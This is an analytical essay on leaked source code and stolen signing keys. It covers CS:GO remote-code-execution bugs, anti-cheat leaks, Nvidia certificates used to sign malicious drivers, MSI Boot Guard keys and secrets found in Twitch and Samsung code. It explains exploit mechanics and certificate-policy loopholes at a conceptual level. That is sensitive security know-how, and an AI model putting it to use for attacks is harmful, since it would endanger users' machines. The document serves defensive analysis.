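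1. Data execution prevention marks the memory that holds data, so that the processor refuses to run instructions from it. The attacker has to piece an attack together from instructions already in the program.
2. Address space layout randomisation loads programs at unpredictable places in memory. The attacker no longer knows where those instructions are, and often needs a second flaw that reveals an address.

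The leaked XP code predates both. Someone who found an overflow in it and confirmed that Windows 10 still had the bug would have only the first part of a working exploit.

But these defences don't stop logic errors, where a program correctly follows wrong instructions. The login flaw that Microsoft patched in 2023, which also went back to Windows 2000, was a logic error. The defences didn't prevent the 2025 file system attacks either, even though that flaw involved memory corruption. So later changes to Windows probably made the leak less useful for attacking current versions, though not useless, and they didn't protect machines that still ran XP.

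### Attacks went unseen

After the 2004 leak, Fisher reported Larholm's claim that hackers were keeping their discoveries for private use. The same could have happened in 2020, and old machines would have made it easier to hide. Palo Alto Networks sells network monitoring as an alternative to security software on the device, but it is right that medical and industrial devices often have too little memory or processing power to run such software properly. An intrusion on one of these devices may leave few records, and investigators who find it have no obvious way to tell whether the attacker had read the source code.

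A rough calculation shows how much could stay hidden. Suppose defenders notice half of all attacks that rely on the leak, and can trace one in ten of those to it. Each attack then has a 5% chance of being publicly tied to the leak. If the attacks are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no public link is

```
P(no link) = 0.95^n
```

That chance is still 36% with 20 attacks and falls below 5% only at about 60. The two rates are invented, but they are not obviously too low, because people can rarely establish how an attacker found a flaw. Small numbers of events can also hide even a doubling of exploitation.

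The calculation wouldn't apply to a worm that spread through XP machines worldwide. Like WannaCry, it would have drawn immediate attention, and researchers would have analyzed its exploit within days. Six years without a known case makes a large, conspicuous attack based on the leak very unlikely, though a few quiet intrusions by careful groups remain quite possible.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

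The first and third explanations work best together, because one accounts for the old machines and the other accounts for supported versions of Windows. The remaining two are harder to assess from public information, but each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers had easier flaws | Investigations of hacked XP machines nearly always find a flaw that was already public | Attackers buy or use new flaws that work only on XP or Server 2003 |
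| Capable groups already had the code | Copies of the XP code on seized computers or in old forum archives, with reliable dates before September 2020 | Established groups start using more flaws in inherited code soon after the leak |
| Windows had changed | Most flaws in the leaked code are gone from current Windows or no longer exploitable there | Many of them still work |
| Attacks went unseen | Seized tools or court records reveal exploits built from the leaked code | A fresh look at stored crash reports and network records from old machines finds no unknown exploits |

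The third explanation is the easiest to test. A reviewer could search the leaked code without looking at later vulnerability reports, list the flaws, and then check whether each one is still in a current copy of Windows. Twinkle did only the first half of this test, on Windows 2000, and had those reports at hand. Microsoft could do the whole test without legal risk, and would learn which old flaws still affect its customers.

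## Leaked game code and the fear of hacked players

The leaked Windows XP code ran on a small number of old machines, most of them hard to reach. An online game runs on millions of up-to-date home computers that routinely connect to strangers' machines, so a flaw in its code is worth much more to an attacker.

### Why one flaw can reach many players

*Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* (CS:GO), a shooting game from Valve, had 26.2 million players in April 2021, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Client-Side Bug* (2021). The game ran on the Source engine, which handles graphics, files and network traffic in several Valve games, including *Team Fortress 2*.

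Anyone could set up a community server for these games. When a player joined one, the server sent maps, 3D models, sounds and a stream of messages, which the client (the program on the player's computer) had to interpret. Cutillas and Jacotot (2024), in *Exploring Counter-Strike*, point out that the client also played other players' voices and opened a web page chosen by the server. They looked for flaws in the client because it accepts far more from the server than the server accepts from it. Much of the code that handles this material is old, and *CS:GO*, by the security research group Neodyme, traces some of the engine's components back to *Quake*, a 1996 game.

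A mistake in any of these parts could let a server's owner take over the computer of everyone who joined. Sometimes the attacker only needed to be another player. PC Gamer's *Team Fortress 2 and CS:GO source code leaks* (2020) reports that in 2017 a security company found a flaw that an attacker could trigger by shooting at an enemy.

Such attacks could also spread. Secret Club's *Wormable remote code execution in Alien Swarm* (2020) describes old flaws in Valve's games that let players attack servers and servers attack players. With both kinds of flaw, one malicious server could infect a player, who would infect the next server they joined, and so on.

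### The Valve leak of April 2020

On 22 April 2020 someone posted source code for CS:GO and *Team Fortress 2* on 4chan. Valve said it was a repost of CS:GO engine code that it had given to partners in late 2017 and that first leaked in 2018. PC Gamer reports that the leak also included some very old parts of *Team Fortress 2*.

Players panicked anyway. PC Invasion's *Team Fortress 2 source code leak CSGO* quotes a well-known member of the *Team Fortress 2* community who told people not to launch the game "under any circumstances" and said that exploits for remote code execution had already been found. Two community server groups, Creators.TF and Red Sun Over Paradise, took their servers offline, but Valentine's *Team Fortress 2, Counter-Strike* quotes Red Sun as saying that its closure was "more of a precaution than an actual threat".

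Valve reviewed the code and said it had found no reason for players to be alarmed, though it recommended playing on its official servers "for greatest security". PC Gamer noted that nobody had confirmed a new vulnerability.

Players were in danger at the time, but not because of the leak. A researcher called Florian had told Valve about a remote code execution flaw in June 2019, and it could still be exploited in CS:GO almost two years later, according to Vice's *Counter Strike bug allows hackers to take over a PC*. Neodyme had reported another flaw on 1 March 2020, and HackerOne, which handles such reports for Valve, had reproduced the attack by 21 March. So at least two attacks still worked when Valve reassured its players. Staying on official servers would have protected them from Neodyme's attack but not from Florian's, which needed only a game invitation.

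The closest thing to a reported attack using the leaked code was a bot that had crashed games a few weeks earlier but had not taken over anyone's computer. Tyler McVicker, who runs a news channel about Valve, said in TechRaptor's *Source Engine source code leak may spell trouble for games* (2020) that the bot's makers had used the code, which had been available since 2018 to people who knew where to look. He called this an educated guess and said he was no security expert.

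PC Gamer's *Steam Invites and TF2 community servers may have been used to hijack* (2021) linked newly announced flaws to the fears of 2020 but did not identify any victims.

### Whether researchers needed the leaked code

Florian's flaw was one of several that researchers made public in spring 2021, a year after the leak. In their own accounts, the researchers mostly describe finding the flaws by methods other than using the leaked code.

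Secret Club's *CVE-2021-30481* (2021) explains Florian's attack. An invitation on Steam, Valve's game store, can include commands that the game runs as it starts. Florian used them to connect the victim's game to his own machine through a feature for administering servers remotely. His machine then sent a ZIP archive that was supposed to contain a screenshot. In an archive of *L* bytes, the error worked like this:

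1. The archive gives the position of the screenshot as byte 4,294,967,294, or 2³² − 2, which is far beyond its end.
2. The game needs one byte from that position. Since the archive is too short, the game reduces the amount to what should be left, L − (2³² − 2).
3. That number is negative, but the variable can hold only positive 32-bit numbers, so it wraps around to L + 2.
4. The game copies L + 2 bytes into a space meant for one. The attacker's data overwrites the neighbouring memory.

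This flaw closely resembles the bitmap flaw from 2004, in which a program also misread a length. Florian estimated that the attack worked about 80% of the time.

His post includes part of the engine's code with what look like the developers' own variable names, so he had probably seen source code by the time he wrote the post. He doesn't say where he got the code or whether he had it in 2019. His report came ten months before the code appeared on 4chan, but after the first leak, in 2018. Another researcher found the same flaw some months after he did.

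Secret Club's *Counter-Strike Global Offsets* (2021) describes how the group's researchers worked from the binary. They found a public list of the game's message formats through Google, then built a proxy, a program that sits between client and server and can read and change the traffic. They altered values in the messages to see what would crash. This exposed a flaw in the split-screen feature, where the client used a number from the server to choose an entry in a list without checking that the entry existed. They also decompiled parts of the client and mention having to name one function themselves, which they wouldn't have needed to do with the source code.

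That flaw wasn't enough on its own, because address space layout randomisation hid the memory addresses they needed. A second flaw, in how the game downloaded files, revealed those addresses. The combined attack worked every time in their tests.

Neodyme used leaked source code and calls it "very helpful", mostly because it is more pleasant to read than machine instructions. The group mentions leaks of Valve code from 2003, 2007 and 2020. But it made its first report seven weeks before the 2020 posting, so that leak can't explain the discovery. Neodyme may have used an older leak, or the copy that had been circulating since 2018. It also learned from cheaters' forums, an official development kit, and a 2017 Mac version of the game that Valve had shipped with debug symbols (function names and other labels that companies normally remove).

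Neodyme found the flaw that started its main attack by accident. The group had written its own server, which happened to report a limit of one player. The client therefore treated the game as a single-player one running on the same computer, and let the server use commands normally forbidden to remote servers. Three more flaws turned that into full control of the machine. The group found one of them by analysing the download code, which had barely changed in years.

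Cutillas and Jacotot give the best indication of how useful the leaked code was. In 2021 they spent about 25 days on CS:GO with the 2017 source code, which was freely available on GitHub, and compared it with the current binary. By reading the code they rediscovered 13 errors. They also found two serious-looking flaws in how the client handled a server's first replies, but Valve had already fixed both. They found the one new flaw worth pursuing by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of malformed files until it crashes. Two nights of fuzzing produced about a hundred different crashes, nearly all useless to an attacker.

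The source code was still useful afterwards for understanding the crash, finding an easier way to trigger it from a server, and identifying features that could help build an exploit. The researchers ran out of time before building one, but thought a motivated attacker could.

In 2022 another researcher found a different mistake, again by reverse engineering. The game splits long messages into fragments, and the client counted how many had arrived without checking which ones. If a server sent the first of three fragments once and the last twice, the client would treat the message as complete and fill the gap with whatever was already in memory. *Offensive on the Source Engine network protocol part 1* (mrnbayoh, 2025) explains that this by itself only revealed information, but it could help with a larger attack.

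| Flaw | Reported to Valve | Use of leaked source code | Fix in CS:GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game invitations (Florian) | June 2019 | Unclear | By 20 April 2021 |
| One-player server and three related errors (Neodyme) | March 2020 | Yes, with the binary | 28 April 2021 |
| Split screen and file downloads (Secret Club) | January 2021 | None mentioned | 28 April 2021 |
| 3D model files (Cutillas and Jacotot) | July 2022 | Yes, but fuzzing found the flaw | None known |
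| Message fragments (mrnbayoh) | November 2022 | None mentioned | None known |

These accounts fit the open-book view fairly well, since skilled people could find serious flaws without the source code. But they come from researchers who reported what they found, and one worried about Valve's lawyers might not mention using leaked code. They also provide little evidence about the years when the leaked code was recent. Someone who had the private copy in 2018 might have found flaws that were gone by the time Cutillas and Jacotot looked. The split-screen flaw may have been among the errors visible in that copy, and Valve didn't fix it until 2021.

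Valve's slowness in fixing flaws probably put players at more risk than the leak did. Anderson's argument that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that vendors fix flaws immediately. Valve took four to 22 months to fix the first three flaws in the table. During that time, anyone who found the same flaws could have used them, with or without the source code.

In February 2025, Valve itself published the client and server game code for *Team Fortress 2* so that people could build new games from it (TF2 Team, *The TF2 SDK has arrived!*, 2025). The release doesn't mean the 2020 leak was harmless, because most of the flaws above were in the engine underneath the game code.

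### What happened at Electronic Arts, Riot and Rockstar

The later thefts raised more concern about cheating. A cheater changes the game on their own computer, perhaps to aim automatically or see opponents through walls. That can ruin a match, but unlike remote code execution, it doesn't give the cheater control of anyone else's machine. Source code can help with both, and news reports often treat them as one danger.

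After the theft of source code for *FIFA 21* and its Frostbite engine in June 2021, Electronic Arts said the intruders had not accessed player data and that it expected no impact on its games. The thieves released the material that summer after failing to get money for it. It is unclear whether cheating increased.

Riot was more open about the risk. In January 2023 it confirmed the theft of code for *League of Legends*, *Teamfight Tactics* and an old anti-cheat system, as Axios' *Riot Games says League of Legends source code stolen in cyberattack* (2023) reports. It refused to pay a ransom. Riot admitted that any exposure of source code "can increase the likelihood of new cheats emerging", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Riot says League of Legends source code has been stolen*. It said it was preparing to release fixes quickly if needed. The head of its *League* studio spoke of "meaningful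 risks" of more cheating, according to Dot Esports.

The hackers then put the stolen code up for auction. HKCERT's *Hackers auction alleged source code for League of Legends* warned that buyers might use it to develop remote code execution exploits, but added that reverse engineering could find the same bugs for little money, though it would take time. The article said it was unclear whether cheat developers would consider the code worth $1 million.

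Rockstar's case is harder to date. According to Gfinity Esports' *The entire GTA V source code leaks online*, intruders stole the code for *Grand Theft Auto V* in 2022, and people shared it privately before it appeared publicly in December 2023. The person who published it claimed to have received it that August and said they wanted to stop scammers from pretending to sell it. Abrams, writing for BleepingComputer, thought the files looked genuine but couldn't verify them independently, and Rockstar did not respond to his questions. SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023) could not authenticate the leak either.

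Gameland's *GTA 5 source code leaked online* repeats, without evidence, a claim that hackers had already used parts of the code to make cheats and malicious modifications for *GTA Online*, the multiplayer version. In January 2023, after the theft but before the code was published, attackers exploited CVE-2023-24059, a flaw in the PC version of *Grand Theft Auto V* that let them change files on other players' computers and, to a limited extent, run code there. The timing fits the map view, but cheat makers had been reverse engineering the game for years, and there is no public evidence that whoever found this flaw had the stolen code.

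### Anti-cheat software has more to lose

A game company can keep some decisions on its own servers, where cheaters can't change them. But a player's computer needs opponents' positions to draw them, and it has to report where the player is aiming. Anti-cheat software tries to detect tampering on the cheater's own computer.

An anti-cheat system has secret keys, but much of its protection comes from cheaters not knowing which files, memory areas or patterns of behaviour it checks. This makes it very difficult to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Someone who has the list of checks can try to avoid them all, and the same is true of an AI lab's rules for detecting misuse.

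Cheaters can learn about these checks without a leak by testing their programs until the game bans them. Companies make this harder by delaying bans and issuing them in batches, so a cheater can't easily tell what triggered the ban. In Swire's terms, the checks then resemble a hidden camera more than a pit covered with leaves. A source code leak could reveal all the checks at once.

Riot's stolen anti-cheat system, Packman, relied on another kind of obscurity, scrambling the game's binary to make reverse engineering harder. According to the fan-written League of Legends Wiki, Packman's designers expected people to work out parts of it and planned to patch those parts, but the theft let cheat makers decipher its protections so quickly that it became obsolete at once. The wiki gives no count of cheaters to support this, and "at once" may be an exaggeration.

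Riot's response suggests that the loss was serious. RiftFeed's *League of Legends Dev States They Will Speed Up Anti-Cheat Improvements* (2023) reports that Riot promised within days to speed up work on a better anti-cheat system for *League*. Packman's replacement, Vanguard, already protected Riot's shooter *Valorant*, but it didn't reach *League* until May 2024, more than 15 months after the theft. Unless Riot substantially changed Packman in the meantime, cheat makers with the stolen code had over a year to use what they learned from it. The change also had a drawback for players, because part of Vanguard runs in the Windows kernel, where it has much deeper access to their computers than an ordinary program does.

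None of these accounts gives a date for the first cheat made with Riot's stolen code. Ban counts might not show whether cheating rose, because a cheater who has read the anti-cheat code is less likely to be caught. A better measure would be a sign of cheating that the stolen software didn't check for, such as inhumanly fast reactions in recorded matches. Riot could compare how often these appeared in *League* and *Valorant* before and after January 2023, using *Valorant* as a control because Riot did not list it among the games whose code the thieves took.

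## Stolen code-signing keys and signed malware

Attackers can use a stolen signing key immediately, unlike Riot's stolen source code, which cheat makers had to study first. In early 2022 Lapsus$ published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. The first malware signed with them appeared one day later, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*.

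### How code signing works

Besides identifying the publisher, a signature shows whether anyone has changed the program since. The process has six steps:

1. The publisher creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
2. A certificate authority, a company that verifies identities, issues a certificate containing the publisher's name, its public key, and a start and end date. The authority signs the certificate with its own key.
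3. The publisher runs the finished program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Any change to the file gives a different number. The publisher signs this hash with the private key and attaches the signature and the certificate to the program.
4. A timestamping service adds a signed record of the date. This shows that the certificate was still valid at the time, so the program can go on working after the certificate expires.
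5. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the public key. It then follows the chain of certificates up to an authority that it already trusts.
6. If someone steals the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate by putting its serial number on a public list.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why a forger needs only the private key. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the program's hash 4 ("mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33):

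```
Sign:   4^7  mod 33 = 16
Check:  16^3 mod 33 = 4
```

The check gives back the hash, so the computer accepts the program. Anyone who learns the number 7 can sign any other program the same way, and the signature will be identical to the publisher's own. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

Windows is stricter about drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as graphics cards, because many of them run in the kernel and can control the whole machine. Since 64-bit Vista, it has required kernel drivers to be signed. For years, driver makers could get their certificates from outside authorities. Microsoft vouched for those authorities with cross-certificates, which its *Cross-Certificates for Kernel Mode Code Signing* describes as one authority's signature on another's root key. Windows could therefore trace a chain from an Nvidia driver through VeriSign, which issued Nvidia's certificates,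 to Microsoft. But each driver maker had to guard its own private key. Microsoft's *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) says this arrangement "led to abuse and credential theft".

### The Nvidia certificates

Nvidia learned of the intrusion on 23 February 2022, according to a company statement in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*. The thieves wanted Nvidia to make its drivers open source and remove a limit that made its graphics cards less useful for mining cryptocurrency. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that they released only about 20 GB of the 1 TB they claimed to have, but that the release included both stolen code-signing certificates.

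The early samples were mostly well-known hacking tools with a new signature. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* reports that the researcher Florian Roth found Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, and a tool for hijacking other programs. Another researcher, Mehmet Ergene, found a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker control the victim's machine. According to a news report quoted in *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022), by 5 March, ten days after Nvidia noticed the break-in, the samples also included backdoors and Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals often use.

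Most of these tools are ordinary programs, for which a signature is only slightly useful. The signature may lead a user or a lax security product to accept that a file came from Nvidia. It is much more useful for a malicious driver, because Windows might not load the driver without it.

### Why expired certificates still worked

Both certificates had expired. One had been valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers because Microsoft had made an exception to keep old hardware working.

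Starting with version 1607 of Windows 10, new kernel drivers were supposed to need a signature from Microsoft itself. Microsoft (2016) said the rule would not apply to:

- PCs upgraded from an earlier version of Windows
- PCs with Secure Boot, which checks software as the machine starts, turned off
- drivers whose certificate dated from before 29 July 2015 and came from an authority that Microsoft had cross-signed.

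Windows 10 was released on that date. In OSR's *Questions Answers Windows 10 Driver Signing* (2015), a Microsoft representative described the exception as a transitional policy to take some pressure off driver makers.

Microsoft's exception for old certificates depends on when the certificate was issued, not when it was used to sign a driver. A driver written in March 2022 could therefore qualify with a certificate from 2011. Nvidia's second certificate was issued two days before the deadline. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) seems to treat that certificate as outside the exception because it expired after the deadline, but the expiry date doesn't matter under Microsoft's rule.

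Windows accepted drivers signed with these certificates even without a timestamp, as the researcher Bill Demirkapi explained in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. A reliable timestamp would have exposed the forgery by dating the signature to 2022.

The stolen keys helped intruders who were already inside a computer take deeper control of it and disable its security software. The keys didn't get anyone in, because installing even a signed driver requires administrator rights.

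### What the samples show

Most of the early evidence came from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs. Researchers might upload their own tests, so a signed file there doesn't mean anyone attacked a victim with it. Venafi's *Nvidia code signing certificates stolen ransomware group* cites a claim that someone uploaded signed malware to see whether the scanners would accept it.

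In MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, a detection rule that Roth wrote for the leaked certificates had 45 sightings between 7 March 2022 and 19 March 2026, or about 11 a year. The rule matches only files compiled after 1 March 2022, which excludes Nvidia's genuine older software. It also misses files with false compilation dates and older hacking tools that someone signed again, so the number of signed files is probably higher. The count doesn't measure how many people these files harmed.

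Criminals used one of Nvidia's leaked certificates in at least one confirmed case. From early May 2022, about two months after the leak, Unit 42 observed the group behind the Cuba ransomware using a driver signed with one. An unsigned program wrote the driver to the disk and set it up as a Windows service. The driver then compared the name of every running process with a list of security products and shut down any that matched. This made the attackers less likely to be caught before they encrypted the victim's files.

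Unit 42 also reports that by July 2022 the group had hit 27 more organisations than in its previous count, but it does not say how many of them encountered this driver. The US government advisory *AA22-335A* repeats the finding and credits Unit 42, so it isn't independent confirmation.

It is also unclear how much the stolen Nvidia key added. It was useful to the Cuba group, but the group probably could have managed without it. An earlier version of the group's tool did the same job by exploiting a weakness in a legitimate driver that already had a valid signature, a method other ransomware gangs have also used. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described a very similar driver from another attack, with a signature apparently obtained in some other way.

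### Why revocation was difficult

Revoking the certificates could have disabled legitimate drivers that Nvidia's customers already had, because years' worth of them carried the same signatures. In April 2022 David Weston, who was in charge of operating system security at Microsoft, said of a certificate leaked from "a giant vendor": "If we revoke that, everyone's devices may stop ..." (Vumetric, *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender, third-party security tools*, 2022). He didn't name the vendor in that remark, though the description fits Nvidia.

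A certificate authority can choose the date from which a revocation takes effect. If it chooses 1 March, software timestamped in February stays valid. If the date is too late, some of the malware stays valid too. *The Broken Shield*, presented in 2018, found this mistake in real revocations. It also found that some computers never received the revocation information and continued to trust revoked certificates.

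A date can separate old drivers from new malware only if the timestamps are reliable. Windows accepted drivers signed with the Nvidia certificates even without a timestamp, and public tools can backdate a signature, so a new malicious driver could pass for one from 2013.

Microsoft's alternative was a blocklist of particular drivers and certificates. This is more precise, but Microsoft says it typically updates the list only once or twice a year, with major Windows releases, and often holds back some blocks to avoid breaking things that people use. Its description of the list does not mention Nvidia. In 2022 the researcher Will Dormann found that machines enforcing the list were not getting new versions. According to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years*, the failure had lasted three years. Microsoft fixed it in October 2022, according to its *KB5020779—The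 vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release*. Many computers therefore couldn't have received a new block this way during the months when the Cuba group was using its Nvidia-signed driver.

Administrators could act more quickly by following Weston's published advice on using Windows' application control settings to specify which Nvidia drivers a machine could load. This suits a company with a security team better than a home user. Antivirus software could still recognise the malware, whatever signature it carried.

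Microsoft removed the default trust in cross-signed drivers with its April 2026 update, four years after the Nvidia leak. Recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 now accept drivers that Microsoft has tested and signed, plus reputable older drivers on an allow list.

Even then, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a Windows 11 machine starts blocking only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without loading a driver that the new policy would block. If it loads one, the count restarts. This protects people who depend on old equipment, but a machine that regularly loads a malicious driver of this kind may never start blocking it.

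The allow list could leave another gap because it includes whole publishers as well as individual drivers. It would let the forgeries through if it allowed everything signed with Nvidia's old certificates rather than only particular files. Waxman's announcement doesn't mention Nvidia, so it is unclear which kind of entry covers the company's drivers.

### Other exposed keys

Cisco Talos' *Old certificate, new signature* reports thousands of malicious drivers that used the same exception for old certificates as those signed with Nvidia's keys. Talos found a file on GitHub with more than a dozen expired certificates and their private keys, including some from the 2015 Hacking Team leak. Microsoft blocked all the certificates after Talos reported them, but those from Hacking Team had been public for more than seven years by then.

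Old certificates still turn up in malware. Rogue Authority's *Phoning home from the kernel* (2026), an analysis written by an AI agent, describes a kernel backdoor with an expired certificate in the name of a Beijing company. The backdoor is a driver that hides its own files and network connections and waits for commands from a server. Analysts can find a sample long after someone made it, so this discovery doesn't show that Microsoft's new policy failed.

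The 2023 theft from the computer maker MSI exposed keys that are even harder to replace. A group called Money Message demanded $4 million and began publishing the data when MSI didn't pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The security firm Binarly found keys for signing the firmware of 57 products. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before Windows loads. The leak also contained private keys for Intel Boot Guard. Press reports say these keys covered 116 products, though Binarly (2023) later put the number at 166.

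Boot Guard is meant to stop a computer from starting with altered firmware. The manufacturer permanently stores the hash of its public key in the hardware. When the computer starts, it checks that the firmware's public key matches this hash and uses the key to check the signatures that protect the firmware. Someone with the private key can sign altered firmware that passes both checks. MSI can't fix this by choosing a new key, because machines it has already sold accept only the old one. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, made the same point in Duo's *Intel BootGuard firmware signing keys found in MSI data leak*.

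Matrosov also warned, in TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*, that attackers could deliver malicious firmware through MSI's normal update tools. His company sells firmware security. He was describing what the keys made possible, and it is unclear whether anyone has used them in an attack. To get the altered firmware onto a machine, an attacker would still have to trick its owner or break in first.

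Android phones have a similar weakness. Each manufacturer signs the core of the system with a platform key, and another app signed with that key can get the system's permissions. In late 2022 Google disclosed that malware had been found signed with the platform keys of several manufacturers, including Samsung and LG, so the abuse began before the public knew the keys were exposed. A victim still had to install the malicious app. Manufacturers can change the key through a system update, but a phone that no longer gets updates will still accept the old one.

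GitHub came closest to a quick recovery, announcing a new Enterprise Server key the same month its code was stolen. GitHub makes both the product and its signature checker, so it didn't need another company to act.

| Key | Exposed | First known abuse | End of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driver certificates | About the start of March 2022 | One day later | From April 2026, on recent versions of Windows |
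| Hacking Team certificates | July 2015 | Date unclear | Microsoft's block, more than seven years later |
| MSI's Boot Guard keys | Spring 2023 | None established | No practical way on machines already sold |
| Android platform keys | Date unknown | Before the disclosure in 2022 | Phone by phone, through updates |
| GitHub Enterprise Server key | May 2026 | None known | New key announced the same month, then server by server |

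### How long devices go on trusting a key

Attackers began abusing the Nvidia keys as quickly as the keys view predicts. Under that view, the harm should also end once the owner replaces the stolen secrets. But Nvidia's certificates had already expired and remained dangerous because Windows continued to accept them, so replacing them would have changed nothing.

A rough calculation shows which delays matter most. Suppose that a vendor sends out an update that makes computers reject a stolen key, and that each month 20% of the computers still trusting the key install it. The average computer then remains exposed for

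```
1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / 0.2 = 5 months
```

If the vendor waits four years before sending the update, the average exposure rises to 53 months. Slow users account for less than a tenth of that, and the vendor's delay accounts for the rest.

Computers that never get the update also raise the average. If the vendor acts at once but one computer in 20 stays in use for ten years without the update, the average rises from 5 months to about 11. Every computer affected by the Boot Guard keys goes without such an update for as long as it remains in use.

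## Secrets in the code against knowledge of the design

Nvidia's signing keys were unusually powerful because Windows machines everywhere trusted them. Most secrets in a company's repositories open only a database, a cloud account or an internal tool, and the company can usually cancel them without its customers doing anything, but there can be thousands of them. The code stolen from Twitch in 2021 and Samsung in 2022 contained both large numbers of secrets and the design of important systems, so these thefts are useful for comparing the two kinds of exposure.

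### Twitch, Samsung and Microsoft

In October 2021 someone posted nearly all the code of Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, on 4chan. The leak included the code's history going back to the site's early days and reports of what Twitch had paid its streamers, according to Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch*. GitGuardian counted about 6,000 repositories and 3 million documents, including secret projects and employees' own repositories.

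Twitch said that a change to a server's configuration had let an outsider in. It had no sign that login details had leaked, but it reset every streamer's stream key, which lets broadcasting software send video to a channel. Most of the attention went to the streamers' earnings. GitGuardian argued that the secrets in the code were a much more serious problem, though its analysis does not identify anyone who had used them.

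The Samsung files, which Lapsus$ published in early March 2022, had more to do with security. They included the bootloader code for recent phones, according to ITPro's *Nvidia hackers leak 190GB of data allegedly stolen from Samsung*. A bootloader starts the phone and controls which operating system it may run. The thieves also took the code for biometric unlocking and for the small programs that run in TrustZone, a protected part of the processor that guards fingerprints and some passwords.

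Vumetric's *Samsung Confirms Data Breach After Hackers Leak Galaxy Source Code* (2022) quotes the company as saying that the breach involved some source code for Galaxy devices but no personal information about customers or employees. That statement didn't address whether the files would help someone attack a phone. In SecurityWeek's *Thousands of Secret Keys Found in Leaked Samsung Source Code*, Casey Bisson of the code security firm BluBracket warned that if Samsung had lost control of its signing keys, it might be unable to update phones securely. Later that year, Google disclosed malware signed with a Samsung platform key, but no one knows when that key leaked, so it may not have come from this theft.

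Later in March, Lapsus$ published about 37 GB of Microsoft code for Bing, Bing Maps and Cortana, the company's voice assistant. These are largely hosted services, so outsiders had never had access to most of the programs, even as binaries. Microsoft said the intruders had taken no customer code or data, and again played down the loss of its own code. It published this account within days of the theft, too early to report any later abuse.

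### GitGuardian's counts

GitGuardian found nearly 6,600 secrets in the Twitch code and 6,695 in the Samsung code. Its scanner uses detectors that each look for one type of secret. Some secrets, such as the keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, are easy to recognise because they follow a fixed pattern, but most are random-looking strings that are hard to tell apart from other data. For Samsung, GitGuardian used more than 350 detectors but left out the general ones for random strings and passwords, which often raise false alarms. The true number could therefore be much higher.

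It is also unclear how many of these secrets still worked. GitGuardian normally tests a key by trying it on the service it belongs to, but it tested none of the keys from Twitch or Samsung because its attempts would have appeared in the same logs as those of real intruders and could have misled the investigators.

Even a very small share of live keys could matter. Twitch's code contained 194 AWS keys. Suppose that each had a 1% chance of still working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one worked would be

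```
1 − 0.99^194 ≈ 0.86
```

In practice, a team that replaces one old key will often replace the rest at the same time, so the keys are not independent. A working key's permissions also limit the harm it can do, and the count doesn't measure them.

GitGuardian said that about 90% of Samsung's secrets were for internal systems and therefore harder for an outsider to use, while the remaining 600 or so could open services such as AWS and GitHub. The 90% appears to come from adding up the eight most common types of secret, not from checking what each one opened. Five of those eight types are private keys, which make up about three quarters of the total. A private key can be anything from a leftover test file to the key that signs a phone's software, as Nvidia's customers had just discovered. The most dangerous secret in the Samsung files could easily be among the supposedly less useful 90%.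 (The published figures for each type also add up to 6,795, so there is an error of 100 somewhere.)

GitGuardian's article on Twitch ends by recommending the company's own products, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but independent research supports the basic finding that code contains many secrets. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) scanned new public code on GitHub for nearly six months, along with a snapshot of 13% of its open-source repositories, and found leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. Private code may well contain more secrets, since developers expect nobody outside the company to read it. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) says internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, though this figure comes from the vendor alone.

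GitGuardian also tried to search the leaked Twitch code as a thief would. More than 1,100 repositories contained at least one possible secret, far too many to try in random order, so the researchers sorted the keys by what they opened, set aside those marked as tests, and looked for the most recent ones. One AWS key had entered the code on the day of the breach. They also used repository names, and one repository called "Backend/CloudServices" contained 14 AWS keys.

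This makes the line between secrets and design less clear. Anyone can try a password, but knowing how the company's systems fit together helps a thief choose which of several thousand to try first.

### GitHub, Meta and CrowdSec in 2026

While GitHub was replacing its critical secrets in May 2026, the thieves, TeamPCP, were trying to sell its code. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Confirms Breach of Internal Repositories* reports that they wanted at least $50,000 from a single buyer and promised to delete their own copy afterwards. If nobody bought the code, they would publish it for free.

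The most important secrets had already been replaced, so a buyer would have been paying mainly for design knowledge, at about $13 for each of the roughly 3,800 repositories. That seems very cheap for the inner workings of the world's largest code-hosting service. But an asking price is weak evidence of value, particularly when the buyer has to trust criminals to delete their copy. A group that wants to sell quickly may also ask for much less than a patient one.

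GitHub behaved as though the design mattered too. When it replaced the signing key for Enterprise Server, it told customers to prepare for more frequent security updates over the following months. It did not explain why, but most likely its engineers were looking for flaws in the stolen code before anyone else found them. GitHub also promised a fuller report after its investigation, but a limited search did not find one.

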